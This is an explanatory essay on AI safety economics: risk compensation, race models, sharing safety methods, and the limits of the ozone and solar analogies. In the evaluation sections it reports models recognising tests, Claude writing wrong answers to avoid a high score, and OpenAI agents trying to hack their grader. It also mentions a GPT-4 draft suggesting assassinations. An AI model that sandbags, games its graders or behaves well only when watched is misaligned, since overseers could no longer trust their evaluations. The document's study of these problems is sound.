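The percentages depend on the formula chosen for survival, but the direction in which risk changes is the same for a wider class of formulas. If k is zero, capability rises in step with safety work and the risk never changes. A positive k is more realistic, since most people would prefer life without AI to a catastrophe. With a positive k, the system is at first too dangerous to deploy, and each improvement in safety brings more deployment and more risk.

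The third column adds a limit on useful capability. Once the developer reaches the limit, it can't respond to further safety work by adding useful capability, so the risk falls. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. Hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, so early safety improvements led to more flying and therefore more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from flying more recklessly.

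Safety work can therefore increase risk when the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe and is holding capability far below the level it would choose if safety weren't a concern. Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most fields, because often one of these conditions doesn't hold. Developers also take time to respond, so safety work lowers risk until they do.

Misjudging the danger doesn't necessarily change the pattern. A developer with a k of zero that believes its system is twice as safe as it is will run a risk of 86% instead of 63%, but the 86% also stays the same as safety improves.

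The developer gains from every improvement by its own standards, because it accepts more risk only when it values the added capability more. The public may weigh risk against capability differently. In the comments on the post, one reader argued that AI developers and safety researchers disagree mainly about how large the risk is, and would rank the same outcomes similarly. Trammell agreed that beliefs about the risk might matter more than preferences, but he also expects people who care mostly about the next few decades to be more likely to work on capability.

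A safety improvement can leave the public worse off simply because the public and the developer have different values. Suppose both gain equally from each unit of capability, but k is 3 for the public and 1 for the developer. When S rises from 1 to 2, the developer deploys one unit. The developer's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2, while the public's falls from 3 to 2.4.

### The dangerous valley

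*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a similar problem, called the dangerous valley. A developer won't release a very unsafe system, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. If the system becomes somewhat safer, the developer may release it even though the risk to everyone else is still too high.

For example, suppose releasing an AI system would earn the developer $1 billion and benefit other people by $4 billion. A disaster would cost the developer $10 billion and cost society as a whole, including the developer, $1,000 billion. The developer can expect to gain from a release if the risk of disaster is below 10%, but society can expect to gain only if it is below 0.5%. At a risk of 20%, the developer does not release the system. If researchers cut the risk to 5%, the developer releases it and society can expect to lose $45 billion. If they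 cut it to 0.1%, society can expect to gain $4 billion.

Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block a release in the valley. They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if governments take such precautions.

Guest and colleagues also warn that visible success can make people too confident about later systems. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved so strangely in early 2023 that it made the news. They think Microsoft could have prevented much of this behavior with existing methods, but that the failure may have been useful because it alerted the public while doing little harm.

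### Safer technology in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to give up some safety for better performance. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe in which companies trade safety against performance. After a breakthrough, each company could become safer without losing performance, but it could also accept more risk to get ahead of its rivals.

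A simple contest shows how this can cancel the whole benefit. Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize of 1, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. If the winner has performance x, its system causes a disaster with probability λx, and then it gets nothing. A lab with a rival at performance y expects

(x/(x + y))(1 − λx)

When both labs choose their best x, λx is 1/3. If λ is 10%, each lab chooses a performance of 3.3, and if λ is 5%, each chooses 6.7. The risk is 33% either way. The labs don't benefit from the breakthrough, because each still has an even chance of winning and the same chance of disaster.

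If performance can't exceed 8, the risk begins to fall once λ is below about 4.2%, and it reaches 16% when λ is 2%. Modeling Cooperation reports the same pattern in the full model. Small advances in safety research may achieve nothing until companies reach a "performance boundary", beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are already at the boundary, so the research helps most when companies are like this. Total risk can also rise in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

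Compensation is only partial in Gan's race model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, faster safety research makes restraint easier.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found sudden increases in risk. In its model, two states race for a technology that would give the winner a strategic advantage. One state is ahead, and each can deploy its most capable version, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait until it knows more. Each state loses 1 in a disaster but only 0.3 if its rival wins the race, so the rivalry is mild. In the paper's example, the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster.

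The table shows how the states behave as the most capable version becomes safer. The thresholds come from the paper, and the overall risks come from solving the model with the paper's numbers.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most capable version | What the states do while one is ahead | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | Both wait | 4% |
| 17–20% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits | 9–10% |
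| Just below 17% | Both deploy their most capable versions | 18% |
| 10% | Both deploy their most capable versions | 11% |
| 5% | Both deploy their most capable versions | 5% |

The laggard waits while a disaster seems too likely, even though it may lose by waiting. Once the risk drops below 17%, the chance of winning is worth the danger, so the laggard enters and the leader takes more risk too. With these numbers, even cutting the risk of the best version to 5% leaves the race slightly more dangerous than when both states were too afraid to deploy.

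More hostile states will deploy their most capable versions at higher levels of risk, so safety improvements start to help sooner. Stafford and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons may be a case of milder hostility. Major powers had held back from deploying fully autonomous weapons partly because they feared terrible mistakes, and moderately safer versions might end that restraint.

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers a limited test of this with people. If players compensated for risk, they should have chosen Unsafe more often in groups with a lower maximum risk. Players seemed to choose Unsafe more often at 10% than at 60% or 90%, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round. Since players often chose Unsafe even at 90%, there was less room for lower risk to increase unsafe choices.

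### Seat belts and racing cars

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from driving. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the American rules that made seat belts, padded dashboards and other devices mandatory in new cars from the late 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman modeled death rates from 1947 to 1965 based on income, alcohol consumption, drivers' ages and other factors, then used the model to predict deaths from 1966 to 1972 without the rules.

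Actual deaths were about as high as he predicted. Fewer car occupants but more pedestrians died than the equation implied, as one would expect if protected drivers took less care. However, any other change on the roads after 1965 could distort the comparison if the equation left it out. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber found that the result depended heavily on the form of the equation.

Seat-belt laws are a better test because states and provinces adopted them at different times. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory in 1982, Adrian Lund and Paul Zador watched drivers there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law yet. Belt use in Newfoundland rose from 16% to 77%. The researchers measured speed, following distance, behaviour at amber lights and turns across oncoming traffic, and found no sign that drivers took more risks.

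Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states from 1983 to 1997, using seat belt laws to separate the effect of belts from other differences between states. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11. A 10% increase in belt use reduced deaths among people in cars by about 1.3%. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise significantly, so Cohen and Einav found little support for Peltzman's theory.

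The reduction was smaller than the US government had assumed. This could be because drivers partly compensated by taking more risks, or because the most reckless drivers ignored the laws. Trammell points out that drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer, in which case short studies would miss their response. Cohen and Einav's data run for more than a decade after the first state laws, so a large delayed effect should have begun to appear.

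Trammell considers the evidence for compensation especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Racing drivers have more reason to drive dangerously than commuters do, since they may gain a place rather than a few minutes. AI developers in a close race are probably more like racing drivers, so the reassuring results from seat-belt laws may not apply to them.

### Did RLHF make wider release acceptable?

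Trammell's own example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models towards answers that people prefer. He suggests that RLHF, by making models more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones, but he offers no direct evidence for this.

GPT-4's development gives the idea some support. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible, then used it again to make the model less harmful. Nathan Labenz tested the version in between. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating specific leaders in the field, whom it named. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, so it probably would not have released GPT-4 widely without the second round of RLHF.

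Under some company policies, more recent safeguards let a developer release a model that it might otherwise hold back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how several developers released models in 2025 with extra protections, such as filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 this way because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability.

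Other releases suggest that safety concerns were not restraining companies much. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, the computer scientist Stephen Casper listed several failures, including GPT-4o's flattery of users and a version of xAI's Grok that praised Hitler. He said researchers had understood the causes well by the end of 2023. If companies release models without using fixes they already have, better fixes probably won't lead them to release more.

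Casper nevertheless wants to halt research on aligning superhuman systems with their creators' goals. He compares the effect of this research to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal because each journey cost less. He gives no data for AI, and his own examples suggest that developers have so far offset safety gains only to a limited extent by taking more risk. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests this may be changing, since a better alignment method might well have led to its release.

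RLHF is a poor test of the claim because it also makes models more useful. A company might release more models after adopting it because customers want them. A filter against weapons requests would be a better test, since it adds almost nothing to a model's usefulness for ordinary customers. Researchers could check whether companies that adopted such filters early then released more capable models, or gave more people access, sooner than similar companies without them. Internal records of release decisions would be more direct evidence, especially if they showed that a company had planned to withhold a model until a safeguard was ready.

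Such evidence would confirm that safeguards lead to more releases, but total risk might still fall. Anthropic's first classifiers made jailbreaks about twenty times less likely to succeed, so attempts would have to increase about twentyfold to produce as many successes as before. A smaller increase would be enough to keep total risk the same if the newly released model could help with a much worse attack.

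## Does sharing safety methods with competitors lower the tax for everyone?

Publishing a safety method lowers only part of the alignment tax for a developer's competitors. They no longer have to invent the method, but they still have to fit it to their own models and pay to run it. AI developers already share some methods and tools. The clearest case of competitors adopting a shared method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which also made their products better.

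### Inventing, fitting and running

A published method is a public good, because its inventor can't stop others from using it and one company's use doesn't leave less for the rest. Suppose a method costs $100 million to invent, $20 million to fit to another developer's models, and $30 million a year to run. Over three years the inventor pays $190 million, while a competitor that adopts the published method pays $110 million. Publication therefore makes the method worth adopting for a competitor that values it at $150 million, but not for one that values it at $80 million.

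Publishing a safety method lets competitors use it but doesn't reduce what it costs to run. Anthropic's first classifiers, for example, would have cost a competitor far more to run than the 2026 version. If a method stays expensive to run, somebody has to require it or pay for it, as the Multilateral Fund paid for developing countries' move away from CFCs.

A developer will pay for a safety method, rather than free ride on another's research, if its own use of the method is worth more than the full $190 million. It can then decide separately whether to release the method. One reason to release it is that a competitor's accident could hurt the whole industry, for example by bringing stricter rules. Suppose each competitor has a 4% chance a year of an accident that would cost the inventor $500 million, and the method halves that chance. Each competitor that adopts the method then saves the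 inventor an average of $10 million a year. If two adopt it, release pays as long as giving up its advantage costs the inventor less than $20 million a year.

A developer may also share a safety method to improve its reputation, or because it hopes regulators will base their rules on a method it already uses. Outside researchers may then find faults in the method at no cost to the developer.

### Seat belts and nuclear locks

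Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, in 1959. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* says the company "immediately made Bohlin's patent available to all car makers", but Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision to about 1963, when all Volvos had the belts in the front seats. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* says Volvo did not seek royalties or fees from other companies.

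Volvo may have given up less than the story suggests. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new, because another three-point belt already existed. The older belt was Y-shaped, while Bohlin's formed a V and stayed in place under load. If Volvo had demanded high fees, competitors might have challenged the patent or used an inferior design.

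Free access also doesn't explain all of the belt's spread. Regulation probably did more than the open patent to put shoulder belts in American cars. From 1968, the United States required them in the front outer seats of most new cars, though makers could use separate lap and shoulder straps until the 1974 models. University Volvo's *AUTOMOTIVE HISTORY 101*, a dealer's page, overstates the rule by saying it required the three-point belt on all new vehicles.

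Carmakers also had to buy the belts and build anchor points into their cars, and drivers had to buckle up on every trip. In Newfoundland, only 16% wore belts before the 1982 law, more than two decades after Volvo introduced the design. Volvo's estimates of the lives saved range from hundreds of thousands to more than a million, but they measure the effect of the belt and are little guide to the effect of opening the patent.

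The nuclear precedent involved a much more dangerous rival. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These coded locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and the early ones were simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

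The United States stood to gain directly from telling the Soviet Union about its nuclear weapon locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. The locks also would not make Soviet weapons more powerful. But the Soviet Union still had to build its own locks, manage the codes and accept some risk that a lock would delay an authorised launch. It later used locking devices, but its leaders already wanted tight control of their weapons, so it is hard to say how much the disclosure mattered.

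### What AI developers share now

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of RLHF in 2017. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, Anthropic used it in 2022, and Meta described using it for Llama 2 in 2023. Competitors adopted a published alignment method, but they also had a commercial reason to do so, because people preferred the resulting answers.

There is less evidence that companies copy each other's safety methods when those methods mainly protect other people. Several developers now filter requests for help with weapons, for example, but they may have developed similar filters independently.

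Developers also share tools for testing models. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model, the auditor, simulates situations in which the model under test might deceive people or help with something harmful. Another model then scores the transcripts. The Decoder reports that Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models and built it on Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Using this government-funded framework saved Anthropic some work.

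In a later post, Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The post names no competing developer among Petri's users. Some may use it privately, but there is no public evidence that any do. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others in the industry will see its results as neutral. That may remove one reason for a competitor to avoid it.

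Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more directly in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models for the tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. They found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse, and they found some sycophancy in every model except o3.

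Bowman and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that they learned about limitations in their own models from OpenAI's results and that testing OpenAI's models helped them improve their tools. This is evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show that either company adopted the other's methods, because each used its own tests. OpenAI (2025) points out that GPT-5, released after the tests, improved substantially in areas such as sycophancy. The exercise probably contributed little to these improvements, because GPT-5 came out only about a month after the testing ended.

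Companies also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*).

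In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their safety work. It doesn't list what each company changed. The full sharing agreement isn't public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone enforces it.

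The forum provides what economists call a club good, since members can exclude everyone else. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, although the forum plans to try sharing with some outside companies. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect distillation attacks, according to the article *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. In these attacks, a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Detecting them protects the companies' products, so this cooperation is weak evidence that they would share something that only made the public safer.

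### Why developers hold methods back

Competitors are most likely to adopt a safety method that improves their products, but a developer also has the most to lose by sharing such a method, because competitors will use it to win customers. A developer loses little by publishing a method that only adds cost, but competitors have little reason to use it. Sharing therefore most easily spreads methods that improve a product somewhat and whose inventor can give up the advantage, perhaps because it has others or because competitors would soon have found the method themselves.

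Some findings are dangerous to publish. A collection of working jailbreaks helps developers fix their models, but it also helps attackers exploit models that haven't been fixed yet. Sharing findings privately within a group of developers reduces this danger but leaves out developers outside the group. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing, and recommends learning from cybersecurity, where companies have more experience exchanging information about threats.

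Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing not to compete, is another concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the members' lawyers helped define what they would share, and the forum says its arrangements ensure compliance. Exchanging details of a jailbreak seems unlikely to cause legal trouble. Agreeing on when to release a model, or promising one another not to use a safety method until all the companies were ready, would be much riskier.

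An agreement to share inventions can weaken the incentive to make them, because a company that must give its competitors every invention gains no lead by inventing something first. In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. The Justice Department's 1969 case against them treated the agreement as part of a conspiracy to hold back those controls. Volvo also shared its seat belt design a few years later, but it developed the belt before offering it to competitors, who promised nothing in return.

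Adapting a method to another developer's models can also take a lot of work. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic couldn't test o3-pro because the model didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. It also couldn't use tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. Petri's latest version separates the auditor from the model under test, which should make Petri easier to adapt. An add-on makes the tests more realistic by using the instructions and software that surround a model in real use. Outsiders often don't have these, so a model's developer may have to do part of the work itself to get the full benefit.

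Training methods probably take more work to adapt than tests do. A developer has to apply them to its own model, check which abilities the model has lost and adjust the training, and may have to repeat this for each new model.

### Which research could rival governments share?

Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of technical AI safety in which countries such as the United States and China might cooperate. For each area, they ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival the chance to do harm.

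| Area | What rivals might work on together | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident and rules for reporting one | A country shapes the rules to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Testing software or a shared computing cluster | A rival uses it to build more capable systems, or tampers with it |
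| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance also improve it, and tests of weapons knowledge reveal secrets |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. A check on computing can be limited to verifying a claim one side has already made, much as the Open Skies Treaty lets countries photograph one another's territory only with approved sensors of a set resolution. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. The risks in the other two areas depend on the project. For example, testing a model for false or biased answers reveals much less than testing its ability to attack computer networks.

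These are expert judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues don't estimate the benefits of cooperating in each area. The safest areas to share may not be the ones that would most reduce the alignment tax. A way to verify computing use, for example, doesn't make a model cheaper to align. It would help more with an agreement to slow down, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model companies can hold back only if they would discover a competitor's cheating soon enough.

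Cooperation on how to test monitoring and control systems might lower the tax more directly. Bucknall and colleagues think this cooperation would avoid some of the risks of testing the models themselves. Developers in both countries would waste less money on ineffective monitors if they knew which ones worked.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also share knowledge to persuade a rival to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that can each fund AI research. In the model, research brings useful discoveries and may eventually produce a transformative system that gives one state a lasting advantage, but research also causes occasional accidents that harm both.

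In the proposed bargain, the trailing state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the trailing state an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, both return to racing. As long as the bargain holds, the leader is sure to reach the transformative system first, and the trailing state gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

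Paying the other state to stop its research would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. Suppose the other state starts two discoveries behind and accepts yearly payments. After the leader has made ten more discoveries, the other state is twelve behind and no longer a threat, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The other state can foresee this and will refuse the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the other state could take the money and continue its research. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the other state stays two discoveries behind, close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

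In one case that Stafford and Trager work out, the bargain holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the state that is behind would rather try to win, and with a lead of three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to stop sharing. A large gap can prevent a race by itself if ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a state that is far behind gives up, but no gap prevents a race if those discoveries are valuable enough.

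The leader keeps its advantage under this bargain, whereas in Gan's open-source case every lab publishes its capability findings at once and nobody gets ahead. Both involve sharing the kind of knowledge companies guard most closely. Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety, so their result doesn't show that sharing makes alignment cheaper. But they expect that persuading one state not to compete through such a bargain would also ease the pressure to cut corners on safety.

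A proposed precedent for an AI bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Military alliances also helped prevent their spread. Some critics think the civilian assistance made it easier for countries to build weapons, and an AI bargain would face a similar difficulty if the older discoveries shared under it could help a state return to the AI race.

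Governments could make such a bargain by treaty, but companies would find it harder. If a leading developer gave a competitor technology in return for a promise to stop building advanced models, a court could well treat the deal as an illegal agreement not to compete, even if the purpose was safety.

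## Where does the comparison with ozone and solar power fail for AI?

Nobody can yet check an advanced AI system for alignment the way anyone can check whether a refrigerator cools or a solar panel generates electricity. This makes alignment harder to sell, reward or require by law. AI also leaves less time to correct mistakes, although it shares some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol.

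| Condition | Ozone | Solar panels and batteries | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known substitute | Pump sprays for aerosols; for refrigerants, candidate molecules that needed more research | A practical solar cell from 1954, a commercial lithium-ion battery from 1991 | Methods for current models, none for systems whose work people can't check |
| A test of whether it works | Laboratories can measure cooling, toxicity and effect on ozone | A meter | Tests of behaviour, which models sometimes recognise |
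| Visibility of cheating | Good wherever stations monitor the air | Little to cheat on, because no treaty required purchases | Poor inside companies |
| Number of producers | A few, with DuPont making about a quarter of the world's CFCs | Many, mostly in China | A handful at the frontier |
| Gain from being ahead of rivals | Moderate | Moderate, because rivals soon catch up | Possibly decisive |
| Time available | 13 years from first warning to treaty | About six decades from first practical cell to cheap electricity | Perhaps a few years |
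| Harm from one defector | In proportion to its emissions | In proportion to its emissions | Possibly catastrophic |
| Who profits from the switch | Chemical companies with patented substitutes | Buyers, and for a time manufacturers | Customers who want reliability, but few who would pay to prevent rare disasters |

The ozone problem looks easier now than it did at the time. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, credits the treaty's success partly to readily available substitutes. Substitutes were more readily available for spray cans than for refrigerants, but even for refrigerants, chemists knew which molecules to work on and how to tell whether one was suitable. For the most advanced AI systems, alignment researchers don't know which approaches to work on or how to tell whether one works.

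### Buying what nobody can see

In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof asked what happens when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't. His main example was used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they stop selling. Average quality then falls, and so does the price.

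Suppose customers would pay 100 for an aligned AI system and 60 for an unaligned one, and that the aligned system costs 75 to build and the unaligned one 50. If customers could tell them apart, developers would earn 25 on the aligned system and 10 on the unaligned one, so they would build the aligned one. But if half the systems are aligned and customers can't tell which, they will pay 80 for either. Developers then earn 5 on an aligned system and 30 on an unaligned one, so they stop paying for alignment. Customers come to expect this, and the price falls to 60.

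Cutting the alignment tax from 25 to 5 wouldn't change this result, because a developer would still save 5 by skipping alignment and get the same price. The tax has to fall to zero unless developers have a reason besides sales to want alignment, such as fear of an accident in their own data centres.

Inspectors can verify that a refrigerator's coolant won't damage the ozone layer, but nobody can yet verify an AI model's safety in the same way. Although the refrigerator's owner can't see the coolant's effect, a laboratory can identify the chemical from a sample, and chemists know what it does to ozone.

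Akerlof discussed remedies including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Legal liability works somewhat like a guarantee. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness and that liability isn't enough. One reason is that a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other $9 trillion. Brand names help when customers notice bad quality and go elsewhere, so they work better for everyday faults than for rare ones. Licensing depends on having a good test.

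### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In March 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test, along with evidence that its developers would make it unlearn knowledge if it scored too well. In one version of the test, the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 33% of runs, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*. Models that don't reason before answering mentioned one in 1% of runs or fewer.

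In one run, Claude wrote several wrong answers to avoid a high score. It then reasoned that this seemed to be a test of ethics and that it should answer correctly. Its good behaviour in that run seems to have depended on recognising the test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, showed signs of recognising tests about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The tests were different, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the problem shrank after March. Both figures also leave out any cases in which a model recognised a test without showing it.

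Anthropic's researchers therefore looked inside Sonnet 4.5 and found patterns that represented ideas such as fake or suspicious content and grew stronger during training. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. But it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so evaluation awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply makes the model focus more on its ethical principles. Even if this is right, the model would still behave better in tests than elsewhere.

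Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make a good test nearly useless. Suppose 20% of models are unsafe, safe models always pass, and the test catches 90% of unsafe ones. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being unsafe. But if unsafe models recognise the test 80% of the time, and pass whenever they do, the test catches only 18% of them. A model that passes then has a 17% chance of being unsafe, only slightly below the 20% chance before the test.

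Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Researchers could also monitor AI models in real use, but that may be too late for a model that could do great harm the first time it misbehaves. Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested could work earlier, but outsiders rarely have the access needed to do this.

During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Solar power doesn't have this problem, because a panel can't interfere with the measurement of its output.

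### What outsiders can see

The Montreal Protocol's members report how many tonnes of each chemical they make and trade. They can do this without revealing much about how a company makes its products, and scientists can check the figures against measurements of the air. But an AI developer can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, this kind of secrecy makes it harder for companies to hold back.

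Developers also have commercial reasons to keep secret the information needed to judge a model's risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this information can be valuable intellectual property, which has led to disputes with evaluators. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work, partly because details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive.

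Embedded evaluators are meant to get around this problem. In October 2026 Anthropic gave company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams have to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

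Most evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Zvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised. Even so, METR's staff should notice much more easily than outsiders if Anthropic breaks its own rules. They still have no reliable test of alignment, although Anthropic expects its evaluators to spot when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned.

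### One careless developer

Governments had time to find and close illegal CFC-11 factories, but they may get no such chance after an AI catastrophe. A cheap safe method can still bring most of its benefit before everyone uses it. If ten factories each make a tenth of the world's CFCs and nine switch to substitutes, the harm falls by about nine-tenths. Similarly, if ten AI developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is about 40%, and it falls to 5% if nine adopt a perfect safety method.

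Some developers may also be far more dangerous than others. If nine developers each pose a 0.5% risk and a tenth poses a 30% risk, the overall risk is 33%. If only the nine careful developers adopt a method that eliminates their risk, the overall risk falls only to 30%. The safe option therefore has to appeal to whoever cares least about safety. Cheap solar power appeals to people in Texas and Pakistan who care little about the climate because they want the electricity.

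*Why AGI is not like climate change*, by a blogger called act65, argues that the incentives differ. On its scale of 1 to 4, every player gets a 4 in the long run if all cooperate on the climate. In a race to build AGI, two players get 3 each if both cooperate, but if one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

This contrast is overstated, because a country in the ten-country example can also gain by defecting alone. The larger difference is that when cuts are cheap, nine countries still come out well ahead by cutting even if the tenth stops, whereas a developer that holds back while its rival races may lose almost everything it was competing for.

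### How long will failures stay cheap?

When solar panels failed, buyers lost money and some manufacturers went bankrupt, but others could try again. The worst risks of climate change were also mostly decades away. But Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* points out that some experts expect catastrophic risks from AI within several years.

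AI developers get far more feedback than solar manufacturers did, because people use their models constantly and each company releases several a year. But this experience helps only if later models fail in similar ways. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of models that weak would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He considers today's models much more informative. If he is right, researchers have only recently begun to learn what they need, and future models may differ again from today's.

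Amodei notes that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, agents that are just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He may be wrong about the date, but his reasoning only requires capabilities to improve faster than safeguards.

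### What AI has in its favour

AI's greatest advantage for coordination is that it has few leading developers. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate frontier AI, and he doubts others will catch up. When DuPont accepted a CFC phase-out, much of its industry could follow.

A small group can still exclude countries whose support it needs. Matthew Paterson of the University of Manchester told GESDA that five parties drafted the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, and that the countries left out rejected it as illegitimate. China might respond similarly to an American agreement on AI. Its *Global Times* newspaper has already called Amodei's proposal an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues more hopefully, from the record on climate, that a country can act constructively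 without being a natural ally.

Leading companies may also gain from regulation. Adil Najam of Boston University says American and European CFC makers faced growing competition from countries such as Mexico, India and China, and expected to switch to substitutes faster than these rivals. Large AI developers can also afford safety teams that a newcomer can't. But no AI company owns a form of alignment that it could sell at several times the usual price, as DuPont expected to with its substitutes. And the law Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier companies, not to their smaller competitors.

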